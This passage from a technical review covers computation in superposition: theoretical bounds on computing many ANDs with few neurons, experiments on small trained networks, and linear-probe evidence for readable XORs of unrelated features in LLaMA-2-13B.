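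The construction is within a factor of √(log m′) of the lower bound, where m′ is the number of ANDs, but only for very sparse inputs. The basic version allows two features to be on. Allowing v features multiplies the width by a factor of order v·2ᵛ·log m, where m is the number of input features. With a million ANDs, a million input features and omitted constants set to 1, the basic width of √m′ log₂ m′ is about 20,000. Allowing five active features raises it to about 64 million, far more than the million neurons needed to give each AND its own.

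Some limit on sparsity is probably unavoidable, at least for a single layer. Adler and Shavit report an observation by the complexity theorist Ryan Williams that, without such a limit, even slight superposition would refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture. This widely used conjecture holds that no algorithm for finding two vectors in a large collection that have no 1 in the same position is substantially faster than comparing every pair.

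### Stopping errors from compounding

In a network with many layers, each layer takes the previous layer's outputs, including their errors, as its inputs. A simple AND gate can double the error in its inputs, so six layers of such gates could raise an error of 0.01 to 0.64, which is too large to distinguish on from off. Superposition makes this worse because each neuron adds up readings of many features. The number of active features can also grow. If 20 features are on and a layer computes the AND of every pair, 190 of the results are on.

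Two neurons can remove a small error from one gate, but giving every feature its own two neurons would undo the superposition. Hänni and colleagues instead correct the values of the neurons that features share. Their error-correction layer assigns each feature a new random set of about √(d/s) neurons, with a random sign on each. It reads each feature and adds that feature's pattern of +1s and −1s to its neurons, again using one table of weights for both steps. It then rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

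The rounding works because, with exact readings, every total would be a whole number. Errors in the readings shift the totals slightly, and rounding removes the shift as long as it is less than 1/3. Hänni and colleagues build the rounding function from eight ReLUs per neuron, which together form a staircase with flat steps. After rounding, the activations are again a clean sum of feature patterns, except on the rare neurons where three or more active features coincide with the same sign. The remaining error, typically about √(s/d), comes from overlaps between the new patterns and no longer depends on the errors in the old readings.

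This correction fails if each neuron reads too many features. With m features, a neuron connects to about m/√(sd) of them. If each reading is off by about √(s/d), with random signs, the total is off by about

√(m/√(sd)) × √(s/d)

For fixed s, this stays small only while m is below about d^(3/2), which gives the width of about m^(2/3) for deep circuits.

The advantage again disappears at realistic sizes. Suppose d = 10,000 and s = 4. Then d^(3/2) is a million, but with a million features the typical shift in a neuron's total would be 1.4, too large for rounding to help. Reducing the shift to 0.1, so that rounding fails on only about nine neurons in 10,000, limits the layer to 5,000 features, which is half the number of neurons even before counting the extra ReLUs in the staircase.

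For very large networks, Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct errors. They state that a network of depth 2L and width of order m^(2/3)s², ignoring logarithmic factors, can emulate a circuit of depth L, where L may be any fixed power of m. They only sketch the proof. The result covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most s of the circuit's values are on in every layer. This sparsity condition excludes many ordinary circuits. For example, if a layer computes "neither a nor b" for many pairs of sparse features, nearly all its outputs are on.

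The AND layers in such a circuit must also handle features that appear in many gates. Hänni and colleagues divide the gates into groups in which the features on each side of the pairs appear about equally often, and treat each group separately. Adler and Shavit separate frequently used features from rarely used ones for the same purpose.

Adler and Shavit's network can also be chained without accumulating errors, because each stage ends by setting values of at most 1/4 to exactly 0 and values of at least 3/4 to exactly 1. It needs only about √m′ neurons where the alternating network needs m^(2/3). Part of the saving comes from its sparser code, in which each feature uses about log m neurons instead of √(d/s), so each neuron adds up far fewer readings. But a chance overlap of one neuron can change a reading by as much as 1/log m, compared with only √(s/d) in Hänni and colleagues' code. Both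 constructions depend on flat regions around 0 and 1 where small errors have no effect, and there is weak evidence of similar regions in a language model.

### From gates to small networks

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extend this approach from single gates to whole networks. They embed many small networks in a large one and find that the number that fits depends on total parameter count rather than neuron count. Suppose each small network has c neurons per layer and the large network has d. If the small networks shared no neurons, only d/c would fit. But each has about c² weights per layer and the large network has d², so by parameter count there is room for about (d/c)². Ignoring logarithms and constant factors, d = 10,000 and c = 10 would allow a million small networks instead of a thousand. As with gates, only a few can be active on any one input.

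*Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) reports that the original analysis miscalculated the errors across several layers, and that errors in the first construction grow too quickly. It presents a modified construction to fix this. The parameter count still roughly determines how many small networks fit.

### Exact thresholds for a random code

Whether superposition saves anything at a given size depends on constant factors, which none of these bounds specify. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, determine these factors for the random code described earlier, in which k randomly chosen features are on and every pair has its own threshold unit. The width d counts only the stored vector. A unit outputs 1 if the sum of its two features' readings exceeds a bias, and a bias of 3/2 is the midpoint between one and two active features.

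Most errors come from the about km pairs with one feature on. The two features in such a pair should sum to 1, and interference must not raise that sum by 1/2. The interference in a single reading is typically √(k/d). The earlier figures, 16k log m for counting errors and 8k log m for forbidding them, follow from how this interference is shared among the pairs.

For each pair, the interference in a sum of two readings has variance 2k/d, so it exceeds 1/2 with probability about e^(−d/16k). Multiplying this probability by km gives the expected number of errors, which tends to zero once d is above 16k log(km). This threshold is about 16k log m if log k is small compared with log m.

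Controlling the most extreme readings is enough to avoid all errors on a typical draw. The km pairs are built from the readings of only k active and about m inactive features. The largest interference is about √(2k log m/d) on an inactive feature and about √(2k log k/d) on an active one, and the latter is negligible under the same assumption. Even the pair that combines the two extremes stays below the bias once d is above 8k log m.

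At a width of 12k log m, therefore, almost every draw is free of errors, but the expected number of errors is still large. The most likely way for a given pair to fail is for both of its readings to be too high by 1/4. An active feature's reading is that high with a probability of only about m^(−3/8), so usually none of the k active features has such a reading. But when one does, about m^(5/8) inactive features also have readings high enough to cause an error when paired with it. The expected number of errors is then about k·m^(1/4), and almost all of it comes from these rare draws.

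A better bias lowers both requirements by a factor of four. About km pairs have one feature on, but only about k²/2 have both on, so the largest interference among pairs with both on is smaller. The bias can then move from 3/2 almost to 2, which doubles the room for interference on pairs with one feature on. Since interference shrinks as 1/√d, doubling the room reduces the required width to a quarter.

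The constants 16, 8, 4 and 2 are limiting values for very large m. The table also gives the widths from Li and colleagues' fuller formulas for a million features, 20 of which are on.

| Requirement | Bias of 3/2 | Best bias |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of errors tends to 0 | 16k log m (5,400) | 4k log m (3,400) |
| The probability of no errors tends to 1 | 8k log m (4,700) | 2k log m (3,200) |

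The constants alone would give 4,400, 2,200, 1,100 and 550. These figures are too low because log 20 (about 3) is not small compared with log 1,000,000 (about 14). When log k and log m are nearly equal, all four requirements approach 32k log k, so the choice of criterion and bias makes little difference.

Simulations by Li and colleagues support the formulas. With 1,024 features on out of about 10¹², and a width 35% above the threshold for the best bias, 3,984 of 4,096 draws had no errors when the bias was well chosen, compared with only two when it was 3/2. At this size, it made less difference whether the criterion was the expected number of errors or the chance of having none. With a bias of 3/2, the expected number of errors fell below one at a width about 23% above the centre of the transition to error-free draws. The two criteria differed extremely only for an unrealistically large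 code of 1,024⁶⁴ features. All 4,096 draws there were free of errors at a width where the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

In this setting, reading ANDs directly from the code takes more dimensions than recovering the features first. In the example with a million features, the direct method needs 3,200 dimensions, while a decoder that recovers each feature with its own threshold unit and then applies exact AND gates needs about 1,200. Recovering features only requires the smallest active reading to exceed the largest inactive one, whereas reading ANDs directly with a common bias requires the sum of the two smallest active readings to exceed the sum of the largest active reading and the largest inactive one. Recovering the features first saves dimensions but adds a layer with a million units.

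The factor k log m also depends on the code being linear. Li and colleagues describe a nonlinear code with only 2k numbers. Number the features from 1 to m and form the polynomial

Q(y) = the product of (y − l)² over all active features l

The code consists of the polynomial's coefficients. For any pair i and j, the sum Q(i) + Q(j) is 0 when both features are on and at least 1 otherwise. This sum is also a weighted sum of the coefficients, so one threshold unit can compute the AND exactly. But with 20 features on out of a million, some coefficients can be close to 10²⁴⁰, and the unit would need more precision than any real network has to detect a difference of 1.

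All four thresholds assume that the active features are a random sample. Someone who knows the directions can instead choose k − 1 active features whose directions all overlap positively with the readout for one pair. The interference then grows in proportion to k instead of √k. Li and colleagues prove that a guarantee for every such choice, with a bias of 3/2, requires a width of order k² log m when log k is small compared with log m. This is close to the limit that Garg and colleagues found for linear storage. For 20 active features, the required width is about 20 times larger than for a random sample, apart from constants. No adversary chooses the features in real text, but they are not a random sample either, because related properties tend to occur together. If features that often occur together also have overlapping directions, a width based on random inputs will be too small.

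## Do small trained networks learn to compute this way?

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but trained networks get their weights from gradient descent. Gradient descent starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It could produce a shared code, or something simpler, such as a network that computes half the outputs well and ignores the rest. Several researchers have trained networks small enough to tell which happens.

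Some experiments require the network to combine pairs of features, while in others each output depends on a single feature. Any interaction between features is an error in a single-feature task, but a network that computes ANDs must produce interactions for the right pairs. In most experiments each feature has its own input line, and only a few use features that already overlap when they reach the layer.

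The earliest example is a network from Elhage and colleagues that took each feature as a separate input and was trained to output its absolute value. An exact solution takes two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the hidden layer had fewer neurons than there were features. When the features were sparse, each trained neuron served several of them. A final ReLU on each output reduced the error by removing any interference that pushed the output below zero. Adam Newgas objects in *Compressed Computation* that the computation in this task is largely trivial. Because the hidden layer is narrower than the input, it is also hard to separate the effects of superposed features from the effects of having too few neurons.

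### A network trained on every pair

Newgas trained networks on U-AND. In the standard version, each of 100 features had its own input, exactly three features were on at a time, and the network had 1,000 ReLU neurons. A linear readout had to return the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of features. On any input, three pairs have both features on, 291 have one on and 4,656 have neither. The three pairs with both features on would barely affect an ordinary average of the errors, so Newgas weighted the errors to make the three groups count equally. Newgas also used weight decay, which penalizes the squares of the weights.

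Each neuron's input weights settled on two values, typically 0.1 for about three-quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which features got which. The random 0/1 construction also has two values, but most of its weights are zero. In the trained network, every neuron responds to every feature, and every readout uses every neuron.

For any two features a and b, the neurons fall into four classes according to the signs of their two weights. The table shows each class's response when the bias is 0.05 and all other features are off. The share of neurons in each class is calculated as if the signs were independent.

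| Weights for a, b | Share of neurons | Neither on | a only | b only | Both on | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| +, − | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| −, + | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |
| −, − | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Adding the average responses of the two same-sign classes, subtracting those of the two mixed-sign classes and multiplying the result by 4 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, which is exactly the AND. Other weights on the same four classes give any other boolean function of a and b, including XOR.

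The last column shows which neurons produce the AND. In the 0/1 construction, the neurons that connect positively to both features are the AND gates. In the trained network, those neurons only add a and b, and the readout uses them to cancel the additive part of the other classes. The interaction comes from neurons that at least one of the two features turns off. The readout weights are still positive when a neuron's two input weights have the same sign and negative when the signs differ, which is the rule Hänni and colleagues derived for random layers.

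A third active feature disturbs these responses by turning off the quarter of the neurons that connect to it negatively and raising the input to the rest by 0.1. Averaging removes much of this noise, since even the smallest class has about 60 neurons.

Newgas offers two reasons why training produces this dense circuit rather than the sparse one. The first is accuracy. Each neuron is noisier than in the sparse construction, but each readout averages over many more neurons. An approximate argument gives a readout variance of order s²/d for the dense circuit and s/(√d (log m)²) for the sparse one, so the dense circuit is more accurate when s grows more slowly than √d/(log m)². This comparison cannot explain the networks that Newgas trained, which had 100 features and 1,000 neurons. At that size, the sparse construction connects each feature to 67% of the neurons, so it is barely sparse, and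 the dense circuit should be more accurate only when s is below about 1.5.

The second reason, weight decay, is more convincing at this size. Weight decay penalizes the square of each weight, so spreading a computation over many small weights incurs a smaller penalty than concentrating it in a few large ones. The circuit stayed dense even with 4,950 neurons, which was enough for each pair to have its own.

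The most informative baseline is a network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, so training adjusts only the readout. Its readout weights had a similar pattern to those learned when both layers were trained, and its loss was worse by only a constant factor, so gradient descent contributed mostly by training the readout.

Networks no longer learned this circuit when the inputs were less sparse. With ten or more of the 100 features on, and especially with no more neurons than features, some networks learned an additive readout of about 0.4(a + b), with no interaction term. Others left the first layer at its initial values and relied entirely on the readout.

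### Networks trained on chosen pairs

A U-AND network has to make the AND of every pair of inputs available. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks that needed only certain pairs. One network had 16 boolean inputs, 16 hidden neurons and a single output. The inputs were divided into eight pairs, and the network had to output whether both inputs were true in at least one pair.

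The trained weights looked like noise until the researchers put paired inputs side by side and separated the neurons by the sign of their output weight. On each neuron with a positive output weight, the two inputs of a pair had nearly identical weights. For example, the paired inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. These neurons had negative biases, so each acted as a rough AND gate. This is the layout of Adler and Shavit's theoretical construction.

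The sets overlapped, with neuron 4 serving four different pairs. Neuron 4 responded much the same to inputs 3 and 11, which were a pair, as to inputs 3 and 4, which were not. But inputs 3 and 4 had only neurons 0 and 4 in common, so they produced a weaker total signal. They also both activated neuron 3, which had a negative output weight and cancelled much of that signal. Inputs 3 and 11 had weights of opposite sign on neuron 3, so their effects on it largely cancelled.

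Adler and colleagues describe the neurons with negative output weights as essentially computing an XOR. One such neuron detects only half of the XOR, such as "3 without 11", and another must detect "11 without 3". The signs again follow the rule for random layers, although here training adjusted the input weights as well as the readout.

Since the weights of paired inputs differ mainly in sign, their absolute values should match on every neuron. Adler and colleagues used this to recover the formula from the first-layer weights alone, without activations. For each input, they found the other input whose absolute weights correlated most closely with its own. When the network was trained on enough data to do well on new inputs, this almost always recovered every pair. The procedure suits only formulas made of two-input ANDs.

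This network shared neurons between ANDs even though it had twice as many neurons as pairs and could have used a separate neuron for each. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is more likely to find an overlapping code because there are far more overlapping codes than codes with one neuron per AND, but they have not proved this. Together with the dense U-AND circuits at 4,950 neurons, this network is good evidence that a trained network can have polysemantic neurons without being short of neurons.

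A second set of experiments did create a shortage of neurons. The formulas combined between 2 and 64 ANDs, each of four inputs chosen from 32, and the hidden layer had 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Half the examples were near misses, in which some AND had only three of its four inputs on. At all three widths, errors on the training data began to accumulate when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. About half the neurons had negative output weights, so by then each neuron with a positive weight was handling about two ANDs. But the layer as a whole made errors when there were many more ANDs than neurons.

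That result looks less favourable than the one for U-AND, where 1,000 neurons handled 4,950 pairs, but the task was also harder. Each example had four to six of its 32 inputs on, compared with three of 100 for U-AND, and near misses made up half of the training data instead of occurring rarely by chance.

### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

One way to test whether sharing neurons helps is to compare a trained network with the best that a network could do without sharing. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set up such a comparison in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, where they needed a test case for methods that split a network's weights into components. Their network had 100 features and 50 ReLU neurons. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value x between −1 and 1, and the network had to return x + ReLU(x) for each.

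A fixed random embedding turned the features into directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, which the neurons read from and wrote back to. A residual connection added the layer's input to its output. This was supposed to supply the x in the target and leave the neurons to compute ReLU(x).

If each neuron computes only one function, 50 neurons can compute 50 of the functions perfectly but none of the other 50. A feature whose function is left out has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is nonzero, because half its values are negative and have a target of zero, while the squares of the positive values average 1/3. Averaged over all 100 features, the loss of this naive solution is therefore 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss on sparse inputs, so it appeared to compute more than 50 functions.

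Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03, so the connection returned each x along with small multiples of all the other active features. The neurons had to correct those errors too. Bhagat and colleagues show that the task is equivalent to training a plain layer on a different target:

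target = ReLU(x) + Mx

Here x is the list of all feature values, and the mixing matrix M contains the corrections. The second term is linear and unrelated to the 100 functions the network was meant to compute.

The additional task probably lowers the loss because mixing makes the target easier to approximate with 50 neurons. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, so the linear part of the target is x/2 + Mx. When M is zero, this part is equally strong in all 100 dimensions of the input, and 50 neurons must miss half of it. A nonzero M makes it stronger in some directions and weaker in others, so the network can fit the stronger half and add little error by missing the weaker half. The trained weights are consistent with this explanation, since the directions that the neurons read and wrote lay mostly in the 50 dimensions that M strengthened most.

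When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. To test whether mixing was needed only to find a good solution during training, they also took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level. Random matrices worked about as well as the one from the embedding. The loss was lowest when their entries were about 0.03, roughly the size of the overlaps in the original network.

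The full mechanism remained unexplained. Weights built by hand from M alone beat the naive loss but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues also point out that the curves come from single runs without error bars. But a later study, which also changed the loss, found over repeated runs that the advantage still disappeared at M = 0.

### The choice of loss

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x) for each of the 100 features. Each feature was nonzero with probability 2%, and the 50 neurons had no biases. Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers in this dispute.

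Under the usual squared error, the network again learned half the features and ignored the rest. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. The coefficient of variation of the features' errors (their standard deviation divided by their mean) was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, with almost no difference across ten runs.

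A simplified case shows why the exponent matters. Suppose that one feature is on with value 1, and that the network treats all features alike. It outputs g for the active feature instead of 1 and leaks some of the signal into the other 99 outputs. Fifty neurons cannot keep 100 features completely apart. By a general bound on linear readouts that Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, restate, the squares of the leaks must sum to at least g² at these sizes. At best, then, the total squared error is

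(1 − g)² + g²

The smallest possible value is 1/2, at g = 1/2. The naive solution has an error of 0 on half the features and 1 on the other half, so its average is also 1/2. Sharing gains nothing. If the leaks are all equal, each has size g/√99, and the total for the fourth power is

(1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99

This falls to about 0.006 at g = 0.82, while the naive solution still averages 1/2. Sharing replaces a few large errors with many small ones, which leaves the loss unchanged when errors are squared but lowers it when they are raised to any higher power.

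The tie under squared error probably ends when several features are nonzero, with the naive solution doing better. A feature with a negative value can then turn off neurons it shares with a positive one, which cannot happen if each neuron serves a single feature. In the absolute-value network, the final ReLU removed negative leaks without adding error, which may be why that network shared neurons even under squared error.

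The trained network also matches the predicted g. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned on one feature at a time, the output for a positive x was about 0.81x instead of x, with almost no difference between features. They give the same explanation, that shrinking every output also shrinks its leakage into the many outputs that should be zero.

### The code that training found

Under the fourth-power loss, the weights from features to neurons clustered around two values, 0.34 and −0.02. The large weights connected each feature with a set of five to seven neurons, its codeword, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights nearly inverted this code, with a cosine similarity of 0.996 to a scaled pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that is not square.

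Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then tested whether the codeword identifies the feature. They took the activations that feature i produced on its own neurons and placed them on the neurons of feature j. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the largest output was j. Which neurons are active therefore determines which output is largest, and their exact activations matter little.

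The table compares the loss of several other networks with that of the trained one, using the fourth power of the error throughout.

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random weights | about 56 |
| Half the features computed exactly, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| The same, with a constant added to the ignored outputs | about 26 |
| Random codewords, scaled pseudoinverse as output weights | 1.90 |
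| Trained codewords, all weights set by three numbers | 1.13 |
| Best designed codewords, all weights set by three numbers | 1.12 |

The three numbers are the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of the output weights. A network built with them comes close to the trained network but does not fully replace it. The best designed code had five neurons per feature and small overlaps between codewords, so training evidently did not need to find one particular code. Codes that were not adjusted to keep the overlaps small had 1.7 to 2 times the trained network's loss, so small overlaps were necessary.

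Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this network as an empirical example of the random binary codes of Hänni and colleagues. The codes are similar, but the network performs a different operation from the U-AND layer. It has no biases, unlike that layer, so when two of a neuron's features are positive, the neuron adds them, and their interaction term is zero. The network is good evidence that 50 neurons can be trained to compute 100 nonlinear functions, but those functions are not conjunctions, and the network would need different weights to compute any conjunction.

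The loss also matters at other network sizes. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks, with up to 400 neurons each, on a single family of tasks and tested how well an affine readout could separate the features. Under squared error, the best readout's leakage was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum, and in the worst case some feature could not be recovered even with only one feature on. Under fourth-power error, leakage was within 0.02% of the minimum, and the number of active features at which recovery first failed grew with width from about 4.5 to 10.5.

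Borobia and colleagues caution against crediting training for the low leakage, because random codes of the same shape also come within 0.05% of the minimum. The trained codes tolerated more active features than untrained ones, but this advantage shrank from a factor of 1.42 to 1.18 as the networks grew wider. Much as in the U-AND experiments, a good loss function prevents training from discarding features, but the resulting code is only moderately better than a random one.

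### Inputs that already overlap

In all of these tasks the features arrived separately, or in a space with more dimensions than features. In *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a small network on inputs in superposition. The features were tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and predicts, and there were many more tokens than dimensions. Each input was a sum of the directions of a few randomly chosen tokens, each multiplied by a random positive number. The network had to assign equal probability to those tokens and none to the others, whatever the multipliers were.

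The solution resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure for recording which items belong to a set. Each item has a few randomly assigned positions in a list, and adding the item to the set marks all of them. A lookup checks whether all of an item's positions are marked. It never misses a member, but it occasionally reports a nonmember as a member because other items have together marked all its positions.

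In the trained network, each token had a small set of hidden neurons, its positions. Summing the active tokens gave these positions uneven values, because the multipliers differed and some positions belonged to several tokens. The hidden layer evened them out by subtracting the part of each neuron's input above a threshold c. Since h − ReLU(h − c) equals the smaller of h and c, every position of an active token ended up with nearly the same value. The output for each token then summed the values at its positions.

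The network also failed in the way a Bloom filter does. On rare inputs, other tokens covered every position of an inactive token, and the network gave that token about the same probability as the active ones. Tokens with all but one position covered received much less. Gibson acknowledges that the explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for how evenly the network divides the probability among the active tokens.

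Levelling the positions requires an interaction between tokens. A position that two tokens share has the value c whether one or both are on, so its interaction term is −c, as for an OR. But the network uses this interaction to avoid counting a shared position twice. Its outputs indicate which tokens are present, and none depends on a particular pair.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that no toy model had learned computation in superposition through training before Gibson's work. Gibson does not claim this in the post, and whether it is true depends on how computation in superposition is defined.

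| Trained network | What it computes | Inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues (2022) | one function per feature | separate | squared error |
| Newgas (2025) | the AND of every pair | separate | root-mean-square error, weighted |
| Adler and colleagues (2025) | whether any of several ANDs is true | separate | cross-entropy |
| Gibson (2026) | which features are on | superposed | divergence from the target probabilities |
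| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) | one function per feature | separate in the main model | fourth power of the error |

If a trained layer only has to compute more functions than it has neurons, Newgas's network was the first example of computation in superposition, unless the absolute-value network also counts, since it came earlier. Excluding Newgas's network because its inputs were separate would also exclude the main model of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim. A better objection to Newgas's network is that its first layer worked nearly as well with random weights, so training did little to produce the computation there. If the inputs must be in superposition, Gibson's network is the only one in the table that clearly qualifies, provided that identifying the active features counts as computing something new.

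Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried superposed inputs in an appendix. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, the coefficient of variation rose from 0.03 to 0.20, so the network handled the features less evenly but still did not drop half of them. With 1,000 features, 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, the coefficient was 0.06. They checked only this statistic and did not look for the binary code. Each output was again a function of a single feature. None of these experiments trained a network to compute conjunctions from superposed inputs, so the evidence for that case still comes from theoretical constructions.

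## Linear probes that find XORs in language models

The designers of the small networks chose the features used to train them. No list of features exists for a language model, but a linear probe can test whether one of its layers carries a particular combination of features. XOR is a good target because a linear probe can classify the XOR of two features with at most 75% accuracy if the layer only adds them. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks ran experiments to show that probes would not accurately classify XORs of apparently unrelated features in LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. In January 2024 he reported that they did so almost perfectly.

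### A dispute about truth probes

The experiments grew out of an argument about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for determining from a model's activations whether a statement is true, without human labels. CCS pairs two versions of each question, one answered "true" and one answered "false". Only one version can be correct, so CCS looks for a linear readout that gives the two versions opposite values. It first subtracts the average activation of all the "true" versions from each "true" version, and does the same for the "false" versions, so that the readout cannot simply detect the answer word.

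Researchers at Google DeepMind added an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", to the questions. CCS then found a readout that followed the added word instead of the truth. Marks doubted that a linear readout could do this. Both versions of a question contain the same added word, but the readout has to give them opposite values, so it must follow the XOR of "the answer word is 'true'" and "the added word is 'banana'".

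Rohin Shah, who had worked on the DeepMind experiments, replied that the model represents this XOR along a separate direction. Subtracting the group averages removes the direction for the answer word but not the XOR direction. He also suggested that a model might represent the XOR this way because, if a layer has separate directions for a, b and their XOR, later layers can read any boolean function of a and b as a weighted sum.

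Shah guessed that this pattern was common, though he did not claim that it holds for all features. He also guessed that it would be especially useful when a yes-or-no answer follows a statement, because whether the answer is correct is an XOR. Marks turned the idea into a general hypothesis, the "representation of arbitrary XORs". In its strongest form, whenever a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR, even if the XOR serves no purpose in the model. "Linearly represents" here means only that a linear probe classifies the feature accurately, which is close to the weak standard defined earlier. Weaker forms of the hypothesis limit it to the most prominent features, to early layers or to combinations that the model uses.

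Under the strongest form of the claim, a model that represents b XOR c must also represent the XOR of that feature with a, and so on, so 30 features would produce more than a billion XORs. A participant in the discussion proved that no layer of ordinary size could hold them all. If N features can occur in every combination, a layer needs at least about 2^(N/2) dimensions to make every multi-way XOR linearly classifiable. A layer of LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, too few for 25 such features. The proof does not cover sparse features, most of whose combinations never occur, and it does not settle whether a model represents the XORs of pairs.

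### What Marks measured

Marks used about 1,500 statements that place a city in a country, along with the negation of each. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. This gave him three features:

- has_alice: the text begins with "Alice:"
- has_not: the statement contains "not"
- label: the statement is true

"Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" has all three. For each input, Marks took the layer 14 activations at the final full stop. He trained the probes with logistic regression on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

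He cared most about the pair has_alice and has_not, because the model has no evident reason to combine them. All four combinations are equally common in the data, so the 75% ceiling applies. Each city appears once with "not" and once without, under the same name, so the subject of a statement doesn't help predict the XOR. The probe was still perfect or nearly perfect on held-out statements.

A second test removed the information that an additive code would supply. Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the unnegated ones. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but probes for has_alice XOR has_not and for has_not XOR label still worked. In a purely additive code, this step would reduce the best possible XOR accuracy from 75% to 50%, because only the difference between Alice and Bob would remain,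 and the XOR is true for half of the statements with each name.

To see what the probe can use instead, let φ be the change in activations when has_alice turns on in a statement without "not". In a statement with "not", the change is φ + I, where I is the interaction term. After centring, the four combinations lie at

±φ/2 for statements without "not", and ±(φ + I)/2 for statements with it

A readout that is positive along φ and negative along φ + I classifies the XOR perfectly, and one exists whenever the two directions differ, even slightly. The probe's success therefore shows that "not" changes the direction of has_alice, but not how large the change is.

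The change was probably small. Marks plotted the activations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The first component matched has_not and the third matched has_alice, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth component onwards. Researchers in the discussion called a direction with more variation more *salient*, and much of the later argument depended on how salient XORs are.

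Marks also placed the names at the end of the statement and read the activations there. In another version, he added "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed" to the end of random text, and probed for the XOR of the two words. The probes were perfect or nearly perfect in every case he tried.

One of his XORs, has_not XOR label, is less arbitrary than it looks, because it is on exactly when the statement names the city's actual country, whether or not the statement contains "not". It is on for both "Calgary is in Canada" and "Calgary is not in Canada". A model presumably retrieves Calgary's location before it processes the negation, so this XOR may be the simpler feature, and the model may compute truth from it.

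### The control and its limits

A high-dimensional network might make XORs readable by accident. To test this, Marks shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight tables, which destroyed what the model had learned but kept the overall distribution of its weights. Probes could still detect the name and the word "not", but the probe for their XOR did not exceed 75% accuracy, so the readable XOR depended on training.

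Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%, which prompted other researchers to question the data. The scores were this low because the training and test sets were not independent, a mistake that Marks acknowledged. Suppose that ten statements mention India and five of them are true. If the training set happens to contain all five true ones and three false ones, a probe may learn that "India" indicates truth, but the two statements left for the test set are both false.

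This flaw cannot explain the main result. A statement and its negation have opposite values of has_alice XOR has_not, so a probe that memorized the city would do worse on the test set. The flaw is more serious for has_not XOR label, which has the same value for a statement and its negation. If one was in the training set and the other in the test set, memorizing the city would have helped. With about 2,400 training examples and 5,120 dimensions, a probe can easily memorize its training data.

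Marks repeated the two-word experiment with 10,000 inputs to check for this problem. But he agreed that a more demanding test would use features that do not depend on a single token and that probes can clearly read. Another participant suspected that the result depended on the statements being short and uniform.

The most direct evidence against the general hypothesis came from an attempt to reproduce the finding on another, unnamed model. The data were 100,000 Amazon reviews with "Alice" or "Bob" added in front, and the target was the XOR of the name and whether the review was positive. Probes read each feature with more than 90% accuracy but reached only 75% on the XOR at the best layer, as expected if the layer adds the two features. The researcher expressed low confidence in this early result, but it suggests that the XOR becomes much harder to find when one feature depends on a long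 and varied text.

Results were also mostly negative for Pythia-70m, a small model with public training checkpoints. The XOR probe exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer, at training step 16,000.

### Where the XORs might come from

Participants in the discussion proposed four main explanations. Each must produce an interaction term, because XOR = a + b − 2(a AND b). Turning the XOR on moves the activations by half the length of the interaction vector I, so the XOR direction has low salience when the interaction is small.

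**Random nonlinear layers.** A wide enough random layer makes the AND of every pair of features readable if few features are on. This seems to predict that XORs would survive shuffling. One participant tested random lists of +1s and −1s by passing them through ten untrained ReLU layers. Probes could read the XORs when each list consisted of many copies of a shorter one, but not when every entry was an independent feature.

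The difference makes sense because independent entries fill all the dimensions with features that are always active, so any interaction between two of them is lost among the interactions of all the other pairs. Copying reduces the number of features sharing the same space. The shuffled language model may also have had interactions, but they were too small to find with 2,400 examples given the variation from city names. The control shows that random layers alone do not produce interactions as easy to read as those in the trained model.

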